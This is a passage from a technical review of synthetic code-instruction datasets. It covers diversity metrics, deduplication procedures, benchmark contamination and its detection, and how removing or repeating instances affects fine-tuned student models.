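$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{j\ne i} d(x_i,x_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

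*Cluster coverage* measures how evenly a dataset spreads over groups of similar instances in a larger pool. If a share $p_k$ of the dataset falls into cluster $k$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, and $2^H$ is the effective number of clusters. A dataset spread evenly over eight clusters has $H = 3$.

Token statistics need no embeddings. The *type-token ratio* is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number. The *compression ratio* is the original size divided by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher compression ratio by this definition indicates less diversity, although *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a sign of more diversity.

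Yang and colleagues built deliberately repetitive datasets that show what some of these metrics miss. Each row describes 10,000 chat instances, and the two distances are on different scales.

| Dataset | Average pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbor distance | Effective clusters out of 1,000 | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.634 | 0.606 | 890 | 0.870 |
| 5,000 instances, twice each | 0.634 | 0.001 | 840 | 0.871 |
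| 100 instances, 100 times each | 0.634 | 0.001 | 90 | 0.866 |

The average pairwise distance doesn't change, since even an instance with 99 copies is far from most of the other 9,900 instances. The nearest-neighbor distance drops to near zero once every instance has one copy, and is about the same with two copies as with a hundred. Cluster coverage falls when topics are lost but hardly changes when instances are duplicated. The type-token ratio is useless here because the team computed it within each instance and then averaged the results.

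*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) defines the Vendi score as the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues. The score fell by 38% in the second dataset and by 97% in the third.

### Which metrics predict the student's performance

Yang and colleagues proposed *NovelSum*, which adds up a novelty score for every instance:

$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\,\sqrt{\sigma(x_j)}\;d(x_i,x_j).$$

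Here $\pi_i(j)$ is 1 for the nearest neighbor of $x_i$, 2 for the next and so on, so the tenth neighbor has a tenth of the nearest neighbor's weight. The density $\sigma(x_j)$ is high where the original pool is crowded, so a small difference between two coding tasks counts for more there.

They fine-tuned models on chat datasets of 10,000 instances each, selected in different ways, and evaluated the models on two chat benchmarks. The table gives each metric's correlation with performance, averaged over two standard correlation measures.

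| Metric | LLaMA-3-8B, 53 datasets | Qwen-2.5-7B, 25 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |

The 0.97 correlation is probably optimistic. The team designed NovelSum after studying where other metrics failed on the LLaMA datasets, and its correlation there falls to 0.76 if the density weight uses the full value instead of the square root. Nearly half of those datasets also consist of repeated instances, including one with a single instance repeated 10,000 times. Detecting such extremes is easier than ranking two reasonable datasets. The Qwen result is a better test, though it also includes repeated data.

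Li and colleagues found that results depended on whether the diversity was in the instructions or the responses. They selected datasets from 117,000 instructions, all answered by one model, and varied how many different topics or tokens each dataset contained. With 10,000 instances, going from the lowest to the highest variety of response tokens corresponded to a gain of about 5 points on a 100-point comparison score. The same change for instruction tokens corresponded to a loss of about 5 points, and more varied instruction topics to a gain of about 2. Responses with more distinct tokens may simply be longer, and the model that wrote the responses was also the judge. In code, token variety can also come from arbitrary variable names.

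Another approach is to measure coverage against a reference set of tasks the student should learn. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, separate *fidelity*, how close the generated texts are to some reference text, from *diversity*, how well they cover the whole reference set. Suppose the reference set has a string task and a database task at distance 1, and the teacher writes two string tasks identical to the first. Each generated task matches a reference task exactly, so fidelity is 1. To cover the reference set, one of the two generated tasks would have to move a distance of 1, which averages 0.5 per task. The diversity metric divides this by the average distance within the reference set, which is also 0.5 if we count each task's zero distance to itself. The ratio is 1, which gives a diversity of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

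In tests on synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, student models were more accurate when trained on versions with higher diversity scores and similar fidelity. This metric is attractive for code if the builder has a good sample of real requests. None of these three studies measured pass@1, so I would use the metrics to compare versions of a dataset rather than to predict a coding score.

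### Auditing a dataset of 20,000 instances

1. Parse and reprint the code, normalize the instructions, and hash the two separately. Record the share of redundant instances for each, and remove instances only when both match.
2. Compute the Jaccard similarity of all 200 million pairs of instructions, after deleting stock openings such as "Write a Python function to". Use single words for short instructions and shingles for long ones. Do the same for responses, with variables renamed.
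3. Embed the full instructions and list the ten nearest neighbors of each. Check that the embedding model doesn't cut off long ones.
4. Choose cut-offs by reading. Take 50 pairs from each range of similarity, such as 0.90 to 0.95, and mark whether they ask for the same task. If 45 do, the estimate is 90% with a standard error of about 4 points.
5. Run the functions that have compatible arguments on shared inputs, including awkward ones. Read the instructions of those that match before deleting anything.
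6. Keep the best instance of each task, preferably one whose response passes tests, and remove only its direct matches. Read the 20 largest groups, because they often reveal a faulty prompt or an overused seed.
7. Estimate what the tests missed. Draw 200 of the remaining instances at random and read their nearest neighbors in the whole remaining dataset. If 40 have an undetected copy, the rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Don't look for copies only within a random sample of 1,000, since both members of a pair land in it only about once in 400 times.
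8. Compute cluster coverage and nearest-neighbor distance before and after the removals, with the same embedding model and clusters. If you have a sample of real requests, list the clusters that contain many of them and few of your instances.
9. Report the redundant share for each test, together with the text compared, the normalization, the embedding model and the cut-off.

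## Removing test problems from the training data

A training instance that nearly duplicates a benchmark problem raises the score that the builder relies on to judge the dataset. This does more damage than duplication within the training data, which mostly wastes space. Generated data is prone to benchmark contamination even when nobody meant to train on the test problems.

### How benchmark problems get in

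The teacher may have memorized the test problems. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub projects for the text of each HumanEval problem and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Training data taken from GitHub therefore probably contains the whole benchmark many times. The researchers also gave a commercial model the opening words of some HumanEval descriptions. When one prompt stopped after "in ascending order according", the model continued with the sum of the numbers' digits and the original rule for breaking ties, although the prompt had not mentioned digits. Another completion correctly described counting uppercase vowels but left out that only those in even positions count. A teacher that can complete such descriptions can also produce them when a prompt asks for a new exercise.

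Benchmark problems can also be among the seeds. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with a popular evolved dataset of 110,000 instances, probably Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, judging by its size. The training instruction closest to HumanEval's `make_a_pile` problem, which is about piles of stones, begins "Please complete the following code with added difficulty". It keeps the function's name and the stones but adds an argument. Another instruction turns the problem `x_or_y` into C++ with the same example inputs. Since part of the rewriting request is still in the text, someone probably fed HumanEval into the evolution step. Benchmark problems can also enter through logs of real use, because people who evaluate a model send it the benchmark. *Tulu 3* (2024) warns that collections of real conversations, such as ShareGPT and WildChat, are likely to overlap with test sets.

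Simple tasks can coincide by chance. MBPP contains "Write a function to find the perimeter of a square", and the evolved dataset contains "Calculate the perimeter of a square". The number of short, self-contained exercises is limited, so a large dataset will include many that also appear in the benchmark. One can't tell from the text whether such a problem came from the benchmark or was written independently.

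### The Test Leakage Indicator

In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, the paper that introduced the XCoder models, Wang and colleagues measured leakage by counting shared *n-grams*, which are shingles of $n$ words or tokens. Let $G(t)$ be the set of n-grams in a test problem $t$ and $G(r)$ the set in a training instance $r$. The similarity $S$ is the share of the test problem's n-grams that also occur in the training instance. The Test Leakage Indicator (TLI) takes the best match for each test problem and averages over the benchmark $T$:

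$$S(t,r)=\frac{|G(t)\cap G(r)|}{|G(t)|}, \qquad \text{TLI}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{r} S(t,r).$$

Suppose the test problem is "Return the sum of numbers from 1 to n". With $n = 3$ it has seven n-grams, from "return the sum" to "1 to n".

| Training instruction | Shared n-grams | $S$ | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the sum of squares from 1 to n | 4 | 0.57 | no |
| Add up every integer between 1 and n | 0 | 0 | yes |
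| Return the sum of numbers from 1 to n without using a loop | 7 | 1.00 | yes, with a restriction |

The best match scores 1.00. If the benchmark had one other problem, with a best match of 0.10, the TLI would be 55%.

The TLI has an advantage over ROUGE-L for evolved data because extra text in the training instance doesn't lower the score, as the third row shows. But like ROUGE-L, it can miss reworded problems, as the second row shows. The TLI also tends to rise with the size of the dataset, because each test problem has more instances to match. Since it is an average, a value of 43% could mean complete copies of 43% of the problems or partial overlap with all of them. The definition doesn't specify $n$, so only values computed with the same $n$ are comparable.

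### XCoder's cleaning experiment

Most of the datasets that Wang and colleagues tested had a TLI of around 5% on HumanEval. They removed instances from three datasets with higher values until each reached about 5%, then fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on the original and cleaned versions.

| Dataset | Instances | TLI | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
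| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 66,862 | 8.9 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| cleaned (−0.7%) | 66,404 | 4.8 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 12.3 | 33.1 |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 111,183 | 43.2 | 68.3 | 64.0 | 15.3 | 38.7 |
| cleaned (−2.8%) | 108,063 | 4.9 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 13.0 | 34.5 |
| Code-Feedback | 66,383 | 30.5 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 13.8 | 35.2 |
| cleaned (−3.4%) | 64,134 | 4.6 | 56.7 | 51.8 | 14.8 | 38.0 |

The paper's text puts all three datasets above 30%, but its table lists Codefuse-Evol-Instruct at only 8.9. By the table's figure, Codefuse was not badly contaminated, and cleaning it changed little.

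The results for Code-Feedback fit the leakage explanation well. The student model trained on it lost 7.3 points on HumanEval, or 12 problems, but gained 1.0 point on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are unlikely to have been in the data.

The results for Magicoder-Evol-Instruct fit leakage less well. After cleaning, its student scored 2.4 points lower on HumanEval, or four problems, but also 2.3 points lower on LiveCodeBench. These are relative drops of 4% on the supposedly leaked benchmark and 15% on the clean one. The LiveCodeBench drop could be noise. The scores are consistent with a set of 400 problems, on which a score of 14% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the paper reports only one score for each dataset. Alternatively, the filter may have deleted useful instances. It removed 3,120, about 19 for each of HumanEval's 164 problems, and they can't all have been close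 copies unless the dataset repeated HumanEval very often. Training a third student after deleting 3,120 instances at random would have helped to separate these explanations.

Other work gives better evidence of the leak in Magicoder-Evol-Instruct. *Tulu 3* reports that 70.7% of HumanEval's problems overlap with the dataset, according to its overlap test. Matton and colleagues added their evolved dataset to the fine-tuning data for Cohere's Command R Refresh model. The model's score rose by 9 points on HumanEval and 2 on MBPP, but didn't change on LBPP, a set of 161 newly written Python problems. LBPP is harder than HumanEval, so it might not show a real improvement on easy tasks. The small gain on MBPP is stronger evidence of a leak, because MBPP is also easy.

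### Reworded and translated problems

An n-gram filter can't find a problem that the teacher has reworded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) looked for reworded HumanEval problems in Code Alpaca. They took the nearest training instance to each problem and asked GPT-4 whether the two were the same. They found matches for 21 problems, 12.8% of the benchmark. One was `sum_to_n`, which appears in Code Alpaca as `sum_all_nums`, with a loop instead of Python's `sum`. In Evol-Instruct-Code, an evolved dataset of 78,300 instances, they found matches for 13 problems (7.9%).

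The count for Code Alpaca is probably too low, since GPT-4 was given only one candidate per problem. Yet Code Alpaca's TLI of 3.4 is the lowest of the six that Wang and colleagues report, so a low TLI is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

To see how much such copies could inflate a score, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama on altered versions of HumanEval itself.

| Training data | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 13B |
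|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Problems rewritten in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Problems translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Problems translated into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| The original problems | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 at the time. These results are a worst case, because the student models trained only on test problems. But they show that a Python benchmark can leak through C or Java code, so a filter has to search every language in the dataset.

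The same team compared detection methods on 100 rewritten pairs and 100 random ones, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches flagged. A 10-gram filter scored 0 on the rewritten problems, which was nearly guaranteed because the team had kept rewriting each problem until an overlap test no longer caught it. Two embedding models scored 0.90 and 0.94 on rewritten Python but only 0.44 to 0.79 on translations into C and JavaScript. Using embeddings to retrieve similar problems and GPT-4 to judge whether they matched scored at least 0.97 in all three languages. Real datasets are harder because the non-matching candidates are similar tasks rather than random ones.

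Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a much larger search on the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found at least one *semantic duplicate*, a training example equivalent in content to the test item, for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of Codeforces contest problems. Their definition includes training tasks that contain the test problem as a special case or supply the idea needed to solve it. This breadth partly explains why these rates are much higher than those of 2023.

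They then ran the duplicates they had found through existing filters, including 13-gram overlap, MinHash and the pipeline that Olmo's developers had used. No single filter removed more than 0.27% of the MBPP pairs, and all the filters together removed 0.57%. N-gram filters are still common. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports perfect recall for an n-gram filter meant to catch rewritten problems too. But recall depends on which pairs a team tests, and this filter's recall would probably be close to zero on pairs like those from Olmo 3.

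### The risk of deleting ordinary tasks

Luo and colleagues checked whether evolving the instructions had made WizardCoder's data more similar to HumanEval. For each HumanEval problem, they retrieved the most similar instance from each evolution round and had GPT-4 rate the pair's similarity from 1 to 10. The average rating stayed low and didn't rise over the rounds, which is evidence against the idea that WizardCoder improved because its data came to resemble the test. The eight-word matches that Zeng and colleagues counted are weak evidence for that idea.

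The average rating can be low even if a few test problems have exact copies in the training data. If GPT-4 rates 151 problems at 3 and the other 13 at 10 because they have exact copies, the average rises only from 3 to 3.55. Luo and colleagues also filtered the data directly. GPT-4 judged whether each of the five nearest instances to every test problem was a match, and the team removed the matches. If they computed the ratings after this step, low values are to be expected.

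Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *WaveCoder*, compared code instead. They embedded the benchmarks' reference solutions and all the code in three datasets, and found what they call serious leakage from HumanEval into Magicoder-Evol-Instruct. They then deleted the three nearest neighbors of each test problem. For HumanEval that is at most 492 instances, far fewer than the 3,120 that Wang and colleagues removed from the same dataset. Deleting a fixed number removes harmless instances when a test problem has no copies in the data, and leaves copies behind when it has more than three.

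Some leakage may have remained after the cleaning. When Yu and colleagues added the cleaned dataset to their own 20,000 instances, the student's HumanEval score rose from 72.0% to 78.6%, but its MBPP score rose only from 63.6% to 64.4%. This uneven gain suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, since the extra data might just suit HumanEval better.

Filtering can also remove too much. Many benchmark problems are among the most basic exercises in programming, so deleting everything similar would leave gaps in the training data. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a collection of industrial source code, reports that a 13-gram filter removed 907 of 404,720 files. Most of the 907 weren't copied solutions, and 380 of them matched a single generic way of splitting a list in PHP. The loss hardly matters there because it is only 0.22% of the files.

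Removing test problems could matter more in a small instruction dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. At that rate, a dataset of 20,000 instances would contain about eight duplicates of each of MBPP's 500 test problems. Deleting them all could remove up to 4,000 instances, a fifth of the dataset, but fewer if some instances match several problems.

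Their fine-tuning experiment suggests that models do learn something from such instances. They split 420 MBPP problems in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, either as exact copies or as semantic duplicates. Another run used the most similar training examples that weren't duplicates. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points.

| Training data | Half used for training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
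| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar but different tasks | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies mainly helped on the copied problems, as expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates helped about equally on both halves, and they added almost 12 points on HumanEval. Only the HumanEval gain is large compared with its standard error, and memorizing MBPP answers would not easily explain it. The student probably got better at writing short Python functions in general, or at giving answers in the expected form. A strict filter would remove the instances that produced this gain.

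The result also means that builders cannot rely on keeping all the data and reporting the score only on benchmark problems with no match, because duplicates of some problems can inflate the score on the others too. Spiesberger and colleagues found this effect with a realistic share of duplicates on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark without code. Replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of half the benchmark raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 points in three models.

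### A decontamination procedure

1. List the benchmarks before generating anything, including derived versions such as HumanEval+, HumanEval-X and the repair tasks in HumanEvalPack.
2. Clean the seeds first, before evolution multiplies any leaked ones. Repeat the remaining steps on the finished dataset.
3. Search for exact copies of each benchmark's descriptions and solutions. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes removing all whitespace before matching. Search for unusual function names such as `make_a_pile` as well.
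4. Search for shared n-grams. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a typical method, which converts the text to lowercase, removes common English words, builds an index of 13-grams from the benchmarks and leaves out boilerplate. Shorter n-grams are necessary for short problems. The MBPP problem about the perimeter of a square has only ten words, so it contains no 13-gram at all.
5. Embed the instructions and the responses separately, and retrieve the ten nearest instances to each benchmark problem. Have a strong model judge whether each one is the same task or contains it. For HumanEval and the MBPP test set, that is about 6,600 judgments for the instructions and as many for the responses. If all ten neighbors of a problem match, retrieve more until the matches stop.
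6. Run code where possible. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) describes finding similar contest problems by embedding and then running five solutions of the test problem on the training problem's unit tests. If any solution passed, the pair counted as contaminated, which identified 288 problems. When the training instances have no tests, run their responses on the benchmark's tests instead.
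7. Read 100 of the judge's decisions, half of them rejections. In the Olmo 3 search, the judge missed about 17% of the MBPP pairs in which one task was a special case of the other.
8. Separate the matches into two groups. Delete anything that shares an invented rule, a function name or example values with the benchmark. Common exercises, such as summing the numbers from 1 to n, are a matter of judgment, so make one version of the dataset with them and one without.
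9. Train a student on each version, and a third after deleting the same number of instances at random. Report all three scores and the number of instances removed at each step.

### Which scores to trust

HumanEval scores are too high by an unknown amount for students trained on Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, Code-Feedback, or datasets built from them. WizardCoder's scores are more credible because its developers had GPT-4 check the training examples nearest to the test problems. Any of these students may also have a contaminated base model, but that affects a comparison much less if both students start from the same base model.

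The safest way to test a tuned student is with new problems, meaning ones that appeared after the base model's training cutoff, after the teacher's training cutoff and after the builder collected the seeds. People often check only the base model's cutoff. LiveCodeBench's latest version is probably too old to test a student trained on data from a 2026 teacher, and so is LBPP, which has been public since 2024. A builder can collect recent contest problems, or write a hundred or so that resemble the intended use and keep them private.

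A model may score lower on newer problems because they are harder, so a drop alone doesn't prove leakage. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, and that GPT-4o did worse on those published after its November cut-off. The drops appeared mainly on LeetCode and not on the other contest sites. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that later contests tend to be harder, and accounts for this by comparing with models whose training data ends after the last problem in the test. Any decline in those models' scores must come from difficulty. This comparison gave an estimated leakage effect of 5.1 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5, which is too uncertain to count as a detection.

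When the training data isn't public, evaluators sometimes check whether a model can recite the benchmark, but a model that can't may still have trained on it. Zhao (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the problems from two benchmarks and examined two of those problems closely. After fine-tuning, the model's programs for these two problems were closer to the reference solutions but didn't reproduce them, and one program was still wrong.

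When one dataset produces a higher HumanEval score than another, the improvement is believable if it also appears on a second benchmark of similar difficulty with less leakage. The second benchmark has to be easy enough for a difference to show. A small student that solves 13% of LiveCodeBench has little room to decline, so the easy problems, where it scores around 35%, are more informative.

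## What removing or repeating instances does to the tuned model

*WaveCoder* (Yu et al.) says in its introduction that a teacher given a short seed list often produces many duplicate instances, which make instruction tuning less effective. This is plausible, but none of the three papers cited in support tuned a model on duplicated instructions.

Two of the papers study repetition within a single text. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) examines models that get stuck repeating themselves. The more often a sentence has already occurred, the more likely the model is to write it again. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan et al., 2023) describes a similar effect in prompts, where tokens that have occurred together become more likely to occur together again. These results might help explain why a teacher copies its examples, but they don't concern what a student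 learns from a dataset.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* is about pretraining. One of the web datasets it examined contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the deduplicated text reproduced memorized passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. This is good evidence for pretraining, where a model usually sees most of the text about once, but it may not apply to instruction tuning, where developers often repeat the whole dataset several times on purpose.

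Yu and colleagues also compared Code Alpaca with their own dataset, for which GPT-3.5 wrote instructions from varied snippets of open-source code and GPT-4 rejected the bad ones. They fine-tuned StarCoder on equal numbers of instances from each. The table gives the HumanEval scores.

| Instances | Code Alpaca | WaveCoder's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 44.9 |
| 5,000 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 20,000 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

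Better responses from newer teachers are a likelier explanation for Code Alpaca's lower scores than its duplicates are. If duplicates were the cause, the gap should grow with the sample, because a random 1,000 of the 20,000 instances rarely includes both members of a given duplicate pair. The gap was 3.2 points with 1,000 instances and 3.5 with all 20,000, a difference of less than one problem. The comparison across sizes is rough because the team trained on the smallest sample with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

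### Even and uneven repetition

If every instance in a dataset occurs exactly twice, the average loss and its gradient are the same as without the copies. One pass over this dataset is equivalent to two passes over the distinct instances, apart from their order.

Copies change the training objective only when some instances have more of them than others. Allamanis expresses this by splitting the average loss into two parts:

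$$L = (1-d)\,\bar{L} + d\,\beta.$$

Here $d$ is the duplication factor (the redundant share), $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over the distinct instances, and $\beta$ is the average loss over the surplus copies. If every instance has the same number of copies, $\beta = \bar{L}$ and $d$ cancels. If a few tasks have most of the copies, $\beta$ depends mainly on the loss on those tasks.

Two datasets can therefore have the same duplication factor and train the student very differently. For example, two hypothetical datasets could each have 20,000 instances, of which 12,200 are distinct, so $d$ is 39% for both. In one, 7,800 instances occur twice and 4,400 occur once. In the other, 200 instances occur 40 times each and 12,000 occur once. Those 200 make up 1.6% of the distinct instances but get 40% of the weight in the loss.

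A formula from survey statistics, the effective sample size, tells the two datasets apart. If instance $i$ occurs $c_i$ times,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

This gives about 11,200 for the even dataset and 1,200 for the uneven one. A dataset builder who has grouped the duplicates can compute this number in seconds, and it is more informative here than the redundant share.

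Near-duplicates are harder to count because they repeat only part of an earlier instance. For example, evolved versions of the second-largest-number task may share a program, but each adds a requirement, so counting them as full copies overstates the redundancy.

In an older experiment, mild duplication made no visible difference to what a model learned. Allamanis (2019) trained a small code-completion model on JavaScript files, 21% of which were redundant. The duplicate groups averaged fewer than four files. On a test set without duplicates, the model predicted 49.1% of tokens correctly when its training data contained duplicates and 49.2% when it didn't. When test files could also have duplicates in the training set, measured accuracy rose to 55.1%. A completion model from 2019 differs greatly from an instruction-tuned one, but the result fits the formula. It also suggests that duplicates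 can distort the evaluation much more than they affect the model.

### Why the number of updates has to stay the same

Deduplication makes a dataset smaller, so a student trained for the same number of epochs (passes over the data) gets fewer updates. Any change in its score could then come from removing the duplicates or from the reduced number of updates.

The uneven dataset above shows how much this can matter. We assume batches of 64 instances and that the student's skill at a task after $n$ exposures is $1-e^{-n/4}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last column averages this skill over all 12,200 distinct tasks, including any missing from the training data.

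| Training data | Epochs | Updates | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 instances | 3 | 938 | 0.54 |
| The 12,200 distinct instances | 3 | 572 | 0.53 |
| The 12,200 distinct instances | 4.9 | 938 | 0.71 |
| A random 12,200 of the 20,000 | 4.9 | 938 | 0.44 |

When both runs last three epochs, deduplication appears only to cut training time by 39%. When both runs get the same number of updates, it helps a great deal, because the model trains more often on other tasks instead of on 40 copies of each common one. Removing the same number of instances at random harms the model, because it deletes thousands of tasks and still leaves about 24 copies of each common one.

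The curve is an assumption, and real tasks overlap, so the student can learn about one task from another. But the pattern would hold for any curve that levels off. Such a curve also implies that deduplication matters less in long runs. With 12 epochs over the full dataset, the average skill is 0.95, and deduplicating while keeping the number of updates the same raises it only to 0.99.

Matching the number of updates also means matching the learning-rate schedule, which usually lowers the step size towards the end of a run. If a builder stops the longer run early instead, its student won't have completed the schedule, while the student from the shorter run will have.

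### Pruning a dataset by cluster

In the main pruning experiment for code, *Code Less, Align More* (Tsai, Liu and Ren, 2024), the number of epochs was fixed and the number of updates varied. The researchers combined Magicoder's OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct datasets into 185,000 instances and embedded each instruction together with its response. A clustering algorithm grouped the instances in crowded regions and discarded isolated ones as noise. The researchers then sampled from each cluster, favoring instances that were far from others.

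DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was fine-tuned for two epochs on each pruned dataset. The scores are averages over three runs, and the approximate update counts were calculated from the batch sizes in the paper.

| Share kept | Updates | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 47.6 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 56.6 |
| 1% | 40–120 | 64.6 | 58.0 | 74.3 | 61.9 |
| 10% | 70 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 73.0 | 60.2 |
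| 50% | 360 | 71.0 | 64.0 | 78.0 | 64.0 |
| 90% | 650 | 77.0 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| 100% | 720 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 62.3 |

The number of updates for the 1% row is uncertain because the paper describes this subset as about 700 instances, while 1% of 185,000 would be 1,850. The team also used a smaller batch size for it, so this student may have had more updates than the one with ten times as much data.

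Discarding a tenth of the data raised the HumanEval score by 2.7 points, or about four problems, but the HumanEval+ score by only one problem, which is weak evidence of a benefit. In other experiments in the paper, the team kept half the data and used a different clustering algorithm. The HumanEval score then ranged from 67.5% to 73.1%, depending on how they embedded and selected the instances.

The student lost surprisingly little with 10% of the data and a tenth of the updates. Tsai and colleagues take this as a sign of large redundancies in synthetic data. Most of the instances did add little to these scores, but they aren't necessarily near-duplicates. Even the 1% subset gave 17.0 of the 26.7 points that the base model gained on HumanEval from the full dataset. Much of that 17-point gain probably comes from learning the expected form of an answer, which a student could learn from almost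 any varied sample.

It is therefore important to compare a pruned dataset with a random sample of the same size. Tsai and colleagues plot this comparison and report that their method consistently beat random pruning, but they give no scores for random pruning in the text. They also write that their method still outperforms training on the full dataset after removing 90% of the data, but in their table the 10% subset scored lower than the full dataset on all four benchmarks.

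If the advantage over random pruning is real, it seems to come mostly from the clustering, because the rule for choosing instances within a cluster made little difference. This clustering algorithm removes outliers as well as duplicates. Some outliers may be faulty instances, while others may be the only examples of an unusual task. The experiment can't separate the effects of removing duplicates, faulty instances and unusual tasks.

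Magicoder-Evol-Instruct contains leaked HumanEval problems, and cutting the data to 10% probably removed most of them, which may partly explain why the 10% subset lost 3.9 points on HumanEval but only 1.5 on MBPP. The selection method also had some access to the test set, because the team used the benchmark problems to decide how to compress the embeddings before clustering. In a check with half the data, this compression lowered the HumanEval score from 71.8% to 67.5%, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. It is still better to fit any such step to the training data alone.

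### Deduplicating at a constant dataset size

Another way to keep the number of updates constant is to refill the dataset after removing duplicates. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Thoughts*, a project to find good training data for reasoning models. Every version of their dataset had 31,600 instances. The coding questions came from programming contests and a forum for code golf, in which people try to write the shortest possible program. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses, including its long reasoning, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

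The experiment compared no deduplication, exact deduplication and fuzzy deduplication based on characters. The fuzzy score is the length of the longest common subsequence of two questions, divided by the longer question's length. It can give false matches for the same reason as ROUGE-L. "Return the largest number in a list" and "Return the smallest number in a list" share 32 characters in order, and the longer one has 36, so they score 0.89 although they are different tasks.

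The team also varied how many answers the teacher wrote for each question. A set of 31,600 instances can include at most 7,900 different questions with four answers each, or 1,975 with 16 answers each. The table gives the average score on three contest benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench. It omits two combinations because the paper doesn't list them for code.

| Deduplication of questions | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each |
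|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| Exact | – | 28.6 | 25.5 |
| Fuzzy | – | 28.1 | 24.8 |

With four answers, exact deduplication raised the score by 1.3 points. With 16, exact deduplication lowered it by 0.4 points and fuzzy deduplication by 1.1. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points and probably don't include the variation between training runs, so I read these results as showing no clear effect in either direction.

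The overall averages, which include benchmarks in mathematics and science, also differ little. They range from 39.8 for no deduplication with one answer to 41.3 for exact deduplication with four answers. The paper's text gives this gap as 0.7 points, but the averages in its table differ by 1.5. Guha and colleagues decided not to deduplicate the coding questions in their final dataset of 1.2 million instances.

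Repeating the experiment with science questions gave averages between 34.2 and 36.2, again without a consistent order. With mathematics questions, however, exact deduplication raised the overall average by 1.5 to 3.6 points, whichever number of answers the team used. Fuzzy deduplication was worse than exact in all three cases. One possible reason is that a mathematics problem, like many coding tasks, can become a different problem when a number or a condition changes, even though most of the characters stay the same.

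The null result for code doesn't refute the claim in *WaveCoder*. Every question already appears with multiple answers by design, and this repetition is even across questions, so a few accidental copies may add little. The answers to a repeated question also differ, so these instances are less redundant than the exact copies in the invented dataset.

Going from four answers per question to 16 lowered the code score by 1.4 to 3.3 points but hardly changed the overall average. For code, extra questions seem to have helped more than extra answers. However, one answer per question scored slightly lower than four without deduplication.

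### Repeating the whole dataset

Deliberate repetition can help even when fresh data is available. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the *update budget*, the total number of updates in a run, at 51,200. Each batch held one instance, so a student could train on 51,200 instances once, 3,200 instances 16 times, or any other combination with the same product.

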